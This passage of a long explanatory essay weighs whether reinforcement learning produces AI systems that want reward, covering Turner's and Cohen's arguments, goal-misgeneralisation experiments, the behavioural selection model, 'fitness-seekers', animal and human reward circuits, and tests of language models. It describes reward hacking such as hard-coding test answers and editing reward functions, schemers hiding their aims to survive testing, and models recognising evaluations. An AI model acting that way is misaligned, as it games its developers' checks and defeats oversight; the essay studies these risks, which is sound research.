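The proofs about tampering also assume that the agent pursues the objective written in its equations. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the case where training produces a network that pursues a different objective.

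## Whether training on reward produces a system that wants reward

Designers can write an explicit objective into a planning agent, but a policy network has only the dispositions it acquires in training. Researchers disagree about whether those would include a desire for reward.

### Turner's argument

In 2022, many alignment researchers took it for granted that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise its reward. Alex Turner replied that "reward is not the optimization target". He was writing about policy-gradient methods, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

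1. Reward affects a policy only through the update that the learning algorithm makes after the policy has acted.
2. The update makes the same action more likely in similar situations, largely by strengthening the computations that led to it.
3. Those computations need not involve reward. A robot that puts rubbish in a bin probably does so because a rubbish detector became active and triggered a grasp.
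4. Training therefore gives the robot a tendency to put rubbish in bins. It creates a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to choose the robot's actions.

A policy with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose the diamond robot decides to make a delivery with probability

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_d x_d + \theta_r x_r)}}$$

The input $x_d$ is 1 when the robot sees a diamond, and $x_r$ is 1 when it has the thought that a delivery will bring reward. Otherwise they are 0. After a delivery with return $G$, the policy-gradient update is

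$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d + \alpha G(1-\pi)\,x_d, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r + \alpha G(1-\pi)\,x_r$$

Suppose both weights start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $G = 1$. A robot with no concept of reward always has $x_r = 0$, so training never changes $\theta_r$, and its first delivery raises only $\theta_d$, to 0.05. If the robot sees the diamond and also thinks of the reward, its first delivery raises both weights to 0.05. Real networks, unlike this one, can develop new features during training. Turner made a similar correction in November 2022, when he dropped the claim that reward only reinforces existing computations.

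He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward. The diamond robot would meet this definition if it would rather write a 1 to memory without making a delivery than make a delivery that nobody recorded. The definition concerns choices, so a system could meet it without representing reward internally, whereas Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking requires such a representation.

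Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as for reward itself, in answer to the objection that selecting for high reward should produce systems that aim for it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training that selects for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but those proofs assume that the agent tries everything, which a warehouse robot could not do without soon wrecking itself.

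The robot may still learn about its reward later, but on Turner's account it already wants diamonds by then. It can predict that writing a 1 to memory would reinforce the habit of writing ones, and that a robot with this habit would deliver fewer diamonds, so it leaves the memory alone. This step requires the robot to have a fairly definite goal by then, because a robot with only a habit of pushing shiny objects has no reason to protect that habit.

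Turner expected trained systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and he agreed that AIXI would maximise reward.

### The argument Turner withdrew

Part of Turner's case was that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward influenced its actions early in training, before other goals had formed. But a new network has no information that it has a reward. He asked why we should expect the robot, working in a room with blue walls, to think about reward any more than about the walls.

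By 2025, he no longer endorsed this argument. A language model learns from text about reward, reinforcement learning and fictional machines that crave reward before it receives its first reward. In the two-weight policy, $x_r$ can therefore be 1 from the start, so training can strengthen the thought of reward along with the thought of the task.

Turner gives two further reasons why he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A model may imitate the stereotype of a reward-seeking AI in its training data, and developers could probably produce a reward-seeker on purpose, perhaps just by telling the model to seek reward.

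He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without being instructed to or shown examples. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by editing the reward function.

This last condition makes the prediction harder to disprove than his own definition would. Suppose a coding model wants a high score and hard-codes the answers to tests because that is easier than breaking into the grader. It might always prefer reward to the task and still not count against the prediction. Turner classes such behaviour as specification gaming. His essay never denied that this would happen, and he grants that researchers have no reliable way to find out why a model does it.

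He also still rejects the view, which he attributes to Yoshua Bengio, that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. Bengio and colleagues do expect capable systems to tamper with their reward, but they also discuss systems that learn some other wrong goal even when the designers specified the right one.

### Planners and learned algorithms

Turner's argument is weaker for systems that search for high reward when they act. In best-of-*n* sampling, for example, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The combined system optimises the reward model's score even if the language model does not pursue reward.

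A planner in the physical world cannot look up its future rewards, so it has to rely on learned estimates. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's reward model is biased, a better model of the world can make things worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI systems built like brains might behave, argues that an agent may understand its reward process perfectly well without finding the thought of high reward attractive. In his account, a model-based agent imagines a plan, and a learned value function rates it. Reward trains the value function to give high ratings to ideas that were active when reward arrived. If those ideas were about diamonds, the agent plans to get diamonds.

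Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that adapts to reward without further training. Suppose a network chooses repeatedly between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and the two probabilities occasionally swap. A network without memory that has learned to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after a swap until further training changes its weights. A network that remembers its past rewards can switch levers after several zero rewards in a row, without any change to its weights.

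The best such network behaves as if it used Bayes' rule. A zero is four times as likely from the bad lever as from the good one. If the odds of a recent swap are 1 to 500, four zeros in a row raise them to about 1 to 2, and a fifth raises them to about 2 to 1. The network therefore switches after the fifth zero. It clearly tracks reward and acts to get it. It is harder to decide whether the network meets Turner's definition, because the levers have no purpose apart from the payout. Nobody can offer it the task without the reward.

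Giving a network access to its rewards does not guarantee that it will use them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It could observe its past rewards, which were positive for a correct sphere and negative for a wrong one. In training, it could follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative rewards. Following the bot had worked well in training, so the agent had not needed to learn to use its rewards.

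### Cohen's argument from competence

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen argues that an agent cannot be extremely good at getting reward in general unless it is trying to get reward. He imagines an agent that people keep dropping into unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to form ideas about what produces reward in the new game, test them against the reward it receives, and act on the best one. Cohen also expects an agent that has found this strategy useful in new games to discover that it works elsewhere.

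Cohen's opponents answered that people approach a new game with expectations about what counts as success and revise them as they play. Cohen regards this as the same strategy in different words, because reward is the measure of success in these games.

The example shows that some tasks require an agent to model where its reward comes from. But an agent could do this and still treat the score as evidence of what the game's designers want, as Everitt and Hutter's agent does. Cohen replies that such an agent would probably also consider the hypothesis that reward comes from the signal itself, which leads back to the box and the camera. Whether it would then want the signal depends on whether it takes its goal from its reward, which can't be determined from its skill at video games.

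The example may also apply less well to language models, because they usually learn what the task is from a written instruction. They then have less to learn from reward, mainly how the grader departs from the instruction.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Experiments with simpler agents show how training can produce a system that wants neither reward nor the outcome that earns it. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that differs from the intended one but earned the same reward in training.

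*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which it starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not just memorise a route. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

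An agent that runs right picks up many coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. The researchers also tried a proprietary method that proposed two reward functions, one for coins and one for the right-hand end, and let a person pick the correct one. After this one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

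Langosco and colleagues also found that more varied training greatly reduced misgeneralisation, even when they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels.

Their agents had two parts, which learned different goals. The actor, which chose moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated future reward, learned to value the end wall. The critic gave high estimates near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A planner that rated its plans with this critic would have sought out walls, as Byrnes's account would predict.

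In another test, an agent got reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. The agent came to pursue a means, collecting keys, even though its reward function was correct, whereas the designers in Marklund and colleagues' case had rewarded a means by mistake.

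The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### Why more varied training is only a partial remedy

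*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few unusual training levels, as in the 2% result, are not always enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\rho$ of the training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within $\rho$ of the maximum. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum and $\rho \le \varepsilon$, it may have produced an agent with the wrong goal.

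In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second environment, with keys and chests, but only 1% in a third.

They compared this with training in which a second program keeps choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese then faces more and more levels with cheese away from the corner. Perfect training of this kind would, in theory, rule out goal misgeneralisation on every level the program can choose. It often worked in practice where ordinary training failed, but one version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests because the program estimated the best possible return badly.

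*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. Models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose answers by position. Their behaviour also changed on kinds of questions not in the training data. Further training on questions without this pattern reversed the change, but unevenly.

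More varied levels can correct these errors, because going to the corner earns no reward when the cheese is elsewhere, and answering A earns none when A is wrong. But as long as cheese is the only way to get reward, the reward signal cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants reward. If there is another way, such as writing to memory, the mouse that wants reward will get at least as much of it. Searching for levels where the system gets much less reward than it could will therefore not expose a competent reward-seeker.

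### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris brought these possibilities together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They start from the principle that training favours patterns of computation that lead to behaviour which training reinforces. Their main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. In simplified form, their causal graph is

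$$\text{code} \to \text{tests passed, model's score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-term outcomes}$$

"Influence in deployment" means that a pattern still affects what the model does when people use it. One assesses a possible goal by placing it on the graph and asking whether a model that pursued it would act in ways that preserve the goal's influence.

At least three kinds of disposition can earn the maximum reward:

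| Disposition | What it aims for | Why it earns full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward | It does whatever the graders reward |
| Schemer | A long-term outcome, such as many paperclips | It needs reward to keep its influence until deployment |
| Bundle of habits | Various causes of reward, such as passing tests | The habits together cover every kind of training task |

Suppose a task has 20 tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward is the fraction passed. A model that writes the program its developers want passes 19 tests and earns 0.95. A reward-seeker passes all 20, as does a schemer or a model with a habit of satisfying every test it can see. Training then favours these three over the model the developers intended, but all three earn 1.0, so the reward does not favour any one of them over the others.

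The graph also shows why training does not support every goal related to reward. If the computer copies each reward to a log file, a model that wants a high number in the log might edit the file. The edit would not change the reward used in training, so training would not reinforce it. If the model cannot access the file, it has to pass tests to raise the number, and training reinforces passing them.

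When several dispositions earn the same reward, the result depends on which ones training finds most easily. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this tendency to the prior in Bayesian inference. A single goal such as reward is simple and can guide a model in a new task where its habits don't help, but habits need less computation. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal, and this extra step may weaken if it never makes a difference in training. But many long-term goals would lead to scheming. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

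The intended disposition could still survive. Many models probably never try some of the tricks that would have earned more reward during training, so training can't reinforce them. Developers can also change the instructions to permit whatever earns reward, so that a model that follows instructions no longer earns less. Testing models before release may remove visibly bad ones, but it also favours those that hide their aims well.

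### Fitness-seekers

Reward is not the only simple goal that fits this account. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously models that want something close to reward on the graph. He calls the whole group fitness-seekers and describes three main variants:

- One wants a high reward for the current episode.
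- Another wants a high return for its current action, whatever happens to its other actions.
- A third wants influence in deployment and will give up reward to get it.

When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so the first two variants behave identically in ordinary use. Mallen thinks the variant that cares only about its current action may be less likely to take control from people, since one action is rarely enough for that. This only partly reassures him, because the system might still cooperate with itself across separate actions.

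The third variant is harder to detect. Developers can look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they give a model real control over its reward in an isolated container and truthfully tell it so. A model that wants reward now should set the reward to its maximum, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer.

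Developers who train a model until it passes such tests could therefore end up with a model that distrusts honest offers, one that wants to be deployed, or a schemer, instead of the model they wanted. Mallen expects developers to notice something wrong with a reward-seeker at first, but he worries that competition would push them to train away the warning signs.

A reward-seeker could be useful for monitoring another copy of itself. If developers reward it for reporting misbehaviour, it has little reason to protect the other copy. This holds only while the developers can tell which reports are right.

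### How reward-seeking could spread through many tasks

A toy model from March 2026 treats the emergence of reward-seeking as a race. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which a language model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Let $q$ be its average reward on those attempts and $\ell$ its average reward on the others. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,q + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Training can raise $J$ by making reward-seeking more common or by improving the model's ordinary skill at the task. If $p$ and $\ell$ are logistic functions of two parameters, $z$ and $y$, the corresponding gradients are

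$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(q-\ell), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y} = (1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

Suppose reward-seeking starts out in one attempt in a thousand and receives an average reward of 0.8, while ordinary attempts receive 0.3. The gradient is then about 0.0005 for the reward-seeking parameter and 0.21 for the ordinary-skill parameter, so the ordinary-skill parameter moves about 420 times as fast. Reward-seeking may therefore lose its advantage before it can become common.

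The balance changes if the model trains on many tasks and a tendency to think about reward carries over between them. If ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all, the two parameters initially change at the same rate when there are 420 such tasks. The two-weight robot is similar because it can think about reward in every task, but a diamond is present in only one.

In simulations with many tasks, reward-seeking prevailed once the number of tasks passed a threshold, which was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. These results assume that reward-seeking brings an initial advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. Either assumption could be false, because arithmetic and careful reasoning also carry over between many tasks, and a model that thinks about its grader may still need the ordinary skill to satisfy it. The simulations are mainly useful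 for identifying quantities that researchers could measure in small language models.

### Reflection

Both the behavioural selection model and the toy model leave out what a system might do when it thinks about its own goals. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called this an important omission from the behavioural selection model because he expects such reflection to be one of the main influences on what powerful systems want. Mallen has since agreed that it might be the dominant influence.

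Reflection could work against reward-seeking. Turner's robot keeps its interest in diamonds because it considers how writing to its memory would change its future behaviour. But reflection might also lead a model with a set of habits to look for a single goal that makes sense of them. The model could settle on reward, the task or something its developers had never considered, and they could not tell which from its rewards in training.

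Mallen also expects models to change during deployment as they gain longer memories and better ways to communicate. One copy that reached conclusions about what to want could then pass them on to others, even if nobody was training the models on reward at the time.

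## What the reward systems of animals and people show

People learn partly from reward, and they can also think about the brain circuits that supply it. Both sides of the dispute over trained AI systems therefore cite evidence from brains. Those who expect the systems to seek reward point to rats that press a lever for hours to stimulate their own brains. Their opponents note that most people who know what heroin does don't want to take it.

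It isn't obvious what in a brain corresponds to a reward signal. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx says that any candidate should be simple enough for innate circuits to send as a signal for learning, and should be something that a person tries to achieve. There may be no single thing in the brain that meets both requirements.

### Rats and patients with electrodes

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, set out to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to his own account, reprinted on HedWeb as *James Olds*, a group at Yale had found a place in the brain where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had brought it on. He wanted to know whether animals would seek out stimulation elsewhere in the brain. He put a rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. According to the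 National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), he had his insight when the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever that sent a brief pulse of current to one point in their brains. The rats got no food or water for pressing. Those with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, pressed repeatedly. The most active rat averaged 742 presses an hour and practically stopped when the current was off. In later experiments, some rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, which takes the figures from a 1956 article by Olds.

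The rat may press the lever because it expects the pulse and wants it. Or the pulse may strengthen whatever the rat has just done, so that pressing becomes a compulsion whether or not the rat understands what it is getting. Both explanations also fit the language models that learned to give themselves high grades. The experimenters installed the electrode and the lever, so no rat found its own reward circuit, whereas Cohen's agent has to work out where its reward comes from.

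People can at least know what the device does. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began using it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used on the amplitude dial developed a chronic ulcer. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

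Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Their patient is a clearer case of tampering than the rat, because she understood what the dial did and tried to get past its limit. But she is only one patient, and she may have wanted the sensation rather than any signal her brain uses for learning. She also wanted to be rid of the device, at least some of the time.

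In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead (wanting more reward, other things being equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing else). He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one. The woman's requests to limit her access suggest that even she did not always have the strong drive.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

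Dopamine is a chemical that cells in the midbrain release across much of the brain. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of these cells in monkeys. As *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes the experiment, a monkey got apple juice if it pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first the cells fired when the juice came. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired when the light blinked and no longer reacted to the juice.

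The standard explanation is that the cells report a prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the animal expects from state $s$, and $\delta_t$ is how much better things have just turned out than it expected. We assume that juice is worth 1 and ignore discounting.

| Event | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Untrained monkey gets juice | 1 |
| Trained monkey sees the light | 1 |
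| Trained monkey gets the juice it expected | 0 |
| Trained monkey doesn't get the juice it expected | −1 |

If this is right, dopamine is a poor candidate for something to maximise. The formula for prediction error is the same as Ng and colleagues' potential shaping, with the animal's expectation as the potential. If expectations were fixed, an animal that maximised its total prediction error would therefore behave just like one that maximised reward. But the animal learns, so its expectations rise to match its returns and the average error falls towards zero. An animal that wanted positive errors would do well to keep its expectations low or seek out unfamiliar activities. People do enjoy novelty, but many also repeat familiar choices.

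The account also suggests why a rat will keep pressing a lever that sends pulses through an electrode in its brain. Suppose an animal raises its expectation by a tenth of the error each time. After 50 drinks of juice worth 1 each, it expects 0.99 and has almost nothing left to learn. But suppose a pulse produces an error of 1 on every press, however much the animal expected. After 50 presses, its expectation has risen to 5, and it keeps rising. David Redish used this idea in 2004 to model drug addiction. In such a model, the rat learns to overvalue the lever without having any concept of dopamine.

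Other researchers doubt that dopamine signals a prediction error. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that it marks events whose causes are worth learning. On their account, an animal that gets juice looks back for what came before it instead of correcting a forecast. The two accounts lead to the same predictions in many experiments, but to different ones for a mouse that gets sugar water at random times. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, which they take as evidence against the prediction-error account. Pober cites their work but regards the prediction-error model as safe, which seems too strong given that Jeong and colleagues set out to replace it.

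Dopamine cells also respond to things other than reward. A review of the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists novelty and uncertainty, and cites a finding that 14% of these cells fire at unpleasant events such as pain, at least while the animal might be able to control them. An animal that sought whatever makes its dopamine cells fire would sometimes seek pain. These findings make it unlikely that ordinary motivation consists of a desire for dopamine, though someone who has read about dopamine could still desire it.

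### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, holds that dopamine produces wanting, not pleasure. He and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant circuits. Such rats starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when sugar water touches their tongues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) cites this work as evidence that pleasure in taste survives without the reward system. Mice bred to have extra dopamine work harder for sweet food, but their faces show no more pleasure when they get it.

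In Berridge's view, "wanting" is a pull that dopamine gives to a cue, such as a lever or the sight of a syringe. It can grow while pleasure stays the same or fades, which would explain why addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Robert Heath's findings from patients in the early 1960s are consistent with this. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who reported what they felt as they stimulated their own brains, and concludes that patients will stimulate themselves frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

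In a brain, learning, wanting and pleasure can each occur without the others. The rat may be drawn to the lever without enjoying the pulse, so its pressing does not show that it feels bliss. Similarly, a person who lives for pleasure is not necessarily pursuing the learning signal. In the diamond robot, one number in memory both trains the policy and is what a reward-seeker would want. A finding about just one of learning, wanting or pleasure in a brain is therefore weak evidence about a robot that wants its number.

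### Two analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives. In point 16 of his list for MIRI, he observes that people do not explicitly pursue fitness, although selection has worked on that one simple criterion for as long as genes have existed. He concludes that training on an exact loss function does not create a system that pursues it. In point 15, he adds that human behaviour diverged from fitness late and quickly. People kept reproducing after they took up farming, and then invented contraception.

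His explanation, in point 21, is that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. A hominid that misjudged where the water was would go thirsty, but one that wanted sex would do just as well as one that wanted descendants, as long as sex led to descendants. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the premise and adds that human values should be harder to pass on to a machine than fitness, because they are much more complex.

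Turner thinks this is the wrong comparison. A person's reward circuits train that person's values over a lifetime, through many small updates to one brain, which he considers much closer to how developers train a network.

| | Natural selection | Learning in a lifetime | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| What the process reinforces | Genes that leave more copies | Thoughts and actions that precede reward | Actions that precede reward |
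| How often feedback arrives | Once a generation | All through life | After every batch of episodes |
| What the learner ends up wanting | Food, sex, company | Mostly things other than reward | Disputed |

Turner grants that brains differ from neural networks, but argues that evolution differs from network training in nearly all the same ways, and to a greater degree. The comparison with learning over a lifetime also rests on billions of people, while Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution rests on one species. Yudkowsky anticipated such replies, arguing that evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence, and that a child's brain starts with the architecture evolution gave it.

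Both comparisons are evidence against the idea that a learner automatically wants whatever its training selects for. People come to care about their friends and children, so Turner can point to external goals that reward helped to create. But these may not be the goals that the "designer" intended. If evolution stands in for the designer, sweet foods and contraceptives show how far the results can stray from what was intended. The lifetime comparison is therefore good evidence that reward can produce goals about the world, but poor evidence that whoever writes the reward function can choose those goals.

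In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor draws a different lesson from evolution. Natural selection neither models the world nor plans, yet it produced people who do both. A simple policy-gradient algorithm could likewise produce a network that plans with reward as its goal.

### Why people might not want the signal

Byrnes proposes a mechanism to explain why people lack interest in their reward signals. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. Because candy already fully predicts that reward, no prediction error remains to make the thought of brain signals attractive.

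The order in which the child learns about candy and brain signals affects how much reward she expects from each. Let the expected reward be $w_c + w_b$ when she thinks of both the candy and the brain signals, and let each error change both weights equally. If she learned about candy first, $w_c$ is already 1 when she hears about brain signals, so the error is 0 and $w_b$ stays at 0. If she had known about both from the start, each weight would have reached 0.5. Psychologists call this effect blocking and have found it in many animals. Blocking would give less protection to a language model, because the model has read about reward before it receives any.

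In Byrnes's account, the brain may also give most of the credit for a reward to whatever came shortly before it, which excludes the reward signal itself. But the brain may favour simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas, and that could lead it to credit the reward signal.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that people are not evidence of what a system trained only on reward would want, because many human drives are innate. Most people remember feeling attracted to someone before anyone had touched them romantically, so past reward cannot have taught them this desire. If genes build some goals directly into the brain, that would explain why people care about things besides reward.

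He also suspects that evolution added specific defences. Someone who is full could keep chewing food and spitting it out for the taste, but people find this disgusting and pointless. The wish to engage with the real world rather than a daydream may also be innate. A robot would have none of these defences unless its designers added them.

An experiment with rats supports part of Cohen's case. Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water, and the rats learned to avoid it. They then used drugs to create a salt craving that the rats had never had before. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it before tasting salt in this new state. No earlier reward had made the lever attractive. Byrnes infers from such experiments that fixed circuits combine a learned prediction ("this leads to salt") with information about what the body needs.

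Turner's side can answer that it never assumed the brain learns only from reward, since its account also includes learning by prediction and reward circuits hard-coded by genes. An innate attraction could work through those circuits if certain sights trigger reward the first time a person sees them and the person then develops the desire by learning from that reward. This seems plausible for faces and bodies, though it fits the salt experiment less well.

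A better reply is that people often acquire goals about the world that they could not have inherited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fan who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for its own sake. No gene refers to the Blue Jackets, so the fan acquired this goal within his lifetime, probably with some help from reward. Yet he wants the team to win, rather than to feel that it has won. He might well refuse a pill that would make him believe in a victory.

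Cohen could answer that loyalty to a team grows out of innate drives to belong and compete. That is probably true, so the example shows only that reward can help build an external goal in a brain that already has a lot of suitable structure. A network that starts from random weights has no such structure. A language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so neither people nor Cohen's pure reward learner closely resembles it.

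### A theory on which reward is always about something

The dispute so far assumes that wanting reward and wanting diamonds are rival possibilities, but on the theory of desire that Schroeder proposed in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), they could hardly be rivals. Most philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he sees, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say he wants them on.

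Schroeder thinks the brain's dopamine system causes the usual effects of desire. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, to desire $p$ is "to use representations of $p$ to drive reward-based learning". So if a woman's brain releases a positive learning signal when she perceives that her friend is happy, she desires her friend's happiness. The signal is part of the mechanism of desire, and the object of the desire is whatever the representation is about. Someone could also desire the signal itself, but only if representing the signal drove learning in the same way.

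On this view, oddly, a stimulated rat that presses the lever 5,000 times an hour is not satisfying a desire with any of those presses, so it resembles Quinn's man with the radios. The current sets off the learning signal directly, without the rat having to represent anything. The sight of the lever may also come to trigger the signal, but only through its link with the current. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder counts a representation as an intrinsic desire only if it can go on triggering the signal without such a link.

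Applying the theory to the diamond robot requires deciding where the robot ends. Suppose the camera and its program are part of it. The program represents a diamond in the goal area, and this representation produces the 1 that drives learning, so the robot desires delivered diamonds. If the robot tapes a photograph to the lens, it still desires diamonds but has misrepresented the photograph as one. If it writes a 1 into memory, no representation is involved, and the robot is in the same position as the rat. The designers could therefore have a robot that, by the theory's definition, desires diamonds but never delivers any. If they switch off learning after training, the robot desires nothing, even if it keeps delivering diamonds.

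A standard objection is that the theory separates desire from action and feeling. On Schroeder's view, a creature could desire sunny days without being pleased by the sun or doing anything to bring it about, as long as its representations of sunny days drove learning. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes overturns what a word seems to mean. The review finds another problem in his account of hunger. He treats a hungry child's desire for a bread roll as only a means to keeping her blood sugar and other levels steady, but she surely wants more than that for its own sake.

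The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* instead explains desire in terms of pleasure. On this account, to desire something is to represent it as pleasurable, so a robot that feels nothing would have no desires, however it got its reward.

Like Schroeder, Pober ties desire to reward, but he identifies a desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding. He imagines a woman who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Schroeder's theory implies that she desired frog legs, or something about them, all along. Pober finds it more natural that she came to desire them after the first bite. He also argues that a desire has to come before the action it causes, while the reward from getting something comes after the action.

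This change seems to reverse the conclusion about the rat. The lever now predicts the current, and the rat's reward system responds to that prediction, so the rat desires the current. A robot planner that has learned to predict reward from writing to its own memory would desire to write to it on Pober's version, but would still desire diamonds on Schroeder's. Designers who want to know whether the planner will break into the computer have to look at how it chooses its actions, because both accounts are compatible with a break-in.

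## Tests of what trained language models pursue

Developers cannot tell just by watching a language model in training whether it aims to do what they want or to score well with its grader. Both kinds of model earn the same reward when the response the developers want is also the one the grader scores highest. When the two responses differ, the model that aims for a high score earns more, so the update favours it. More varied tasks helped with the agent that ran past the coin, but they do not expose a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards.

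Training against bad behaviour may not change what a model pursues. Højmark and colleagues point out that if developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that graders of that kind of task penalise lies.

An obvious test is to tell a model that its grader and its user want different things, and see which it obeys. Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote its code in the user's preferred style after reasoning that the contrast between grader and user was a test. A model that serves users would choose that style, but so would one that serves graders and expects this grader to reward loyalty to users.

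A model's written reasoning is ambiguous too. Turner notes that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the way AIs talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. These all differ from wanting reward for its own sake, which he argued training would not produce.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

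Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI change what a model believes by training it further on invented documents instead of prompting it. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents imitate company style guides, meeting transcripts, news articles and academic papers, and all of them present some false claim as fact.

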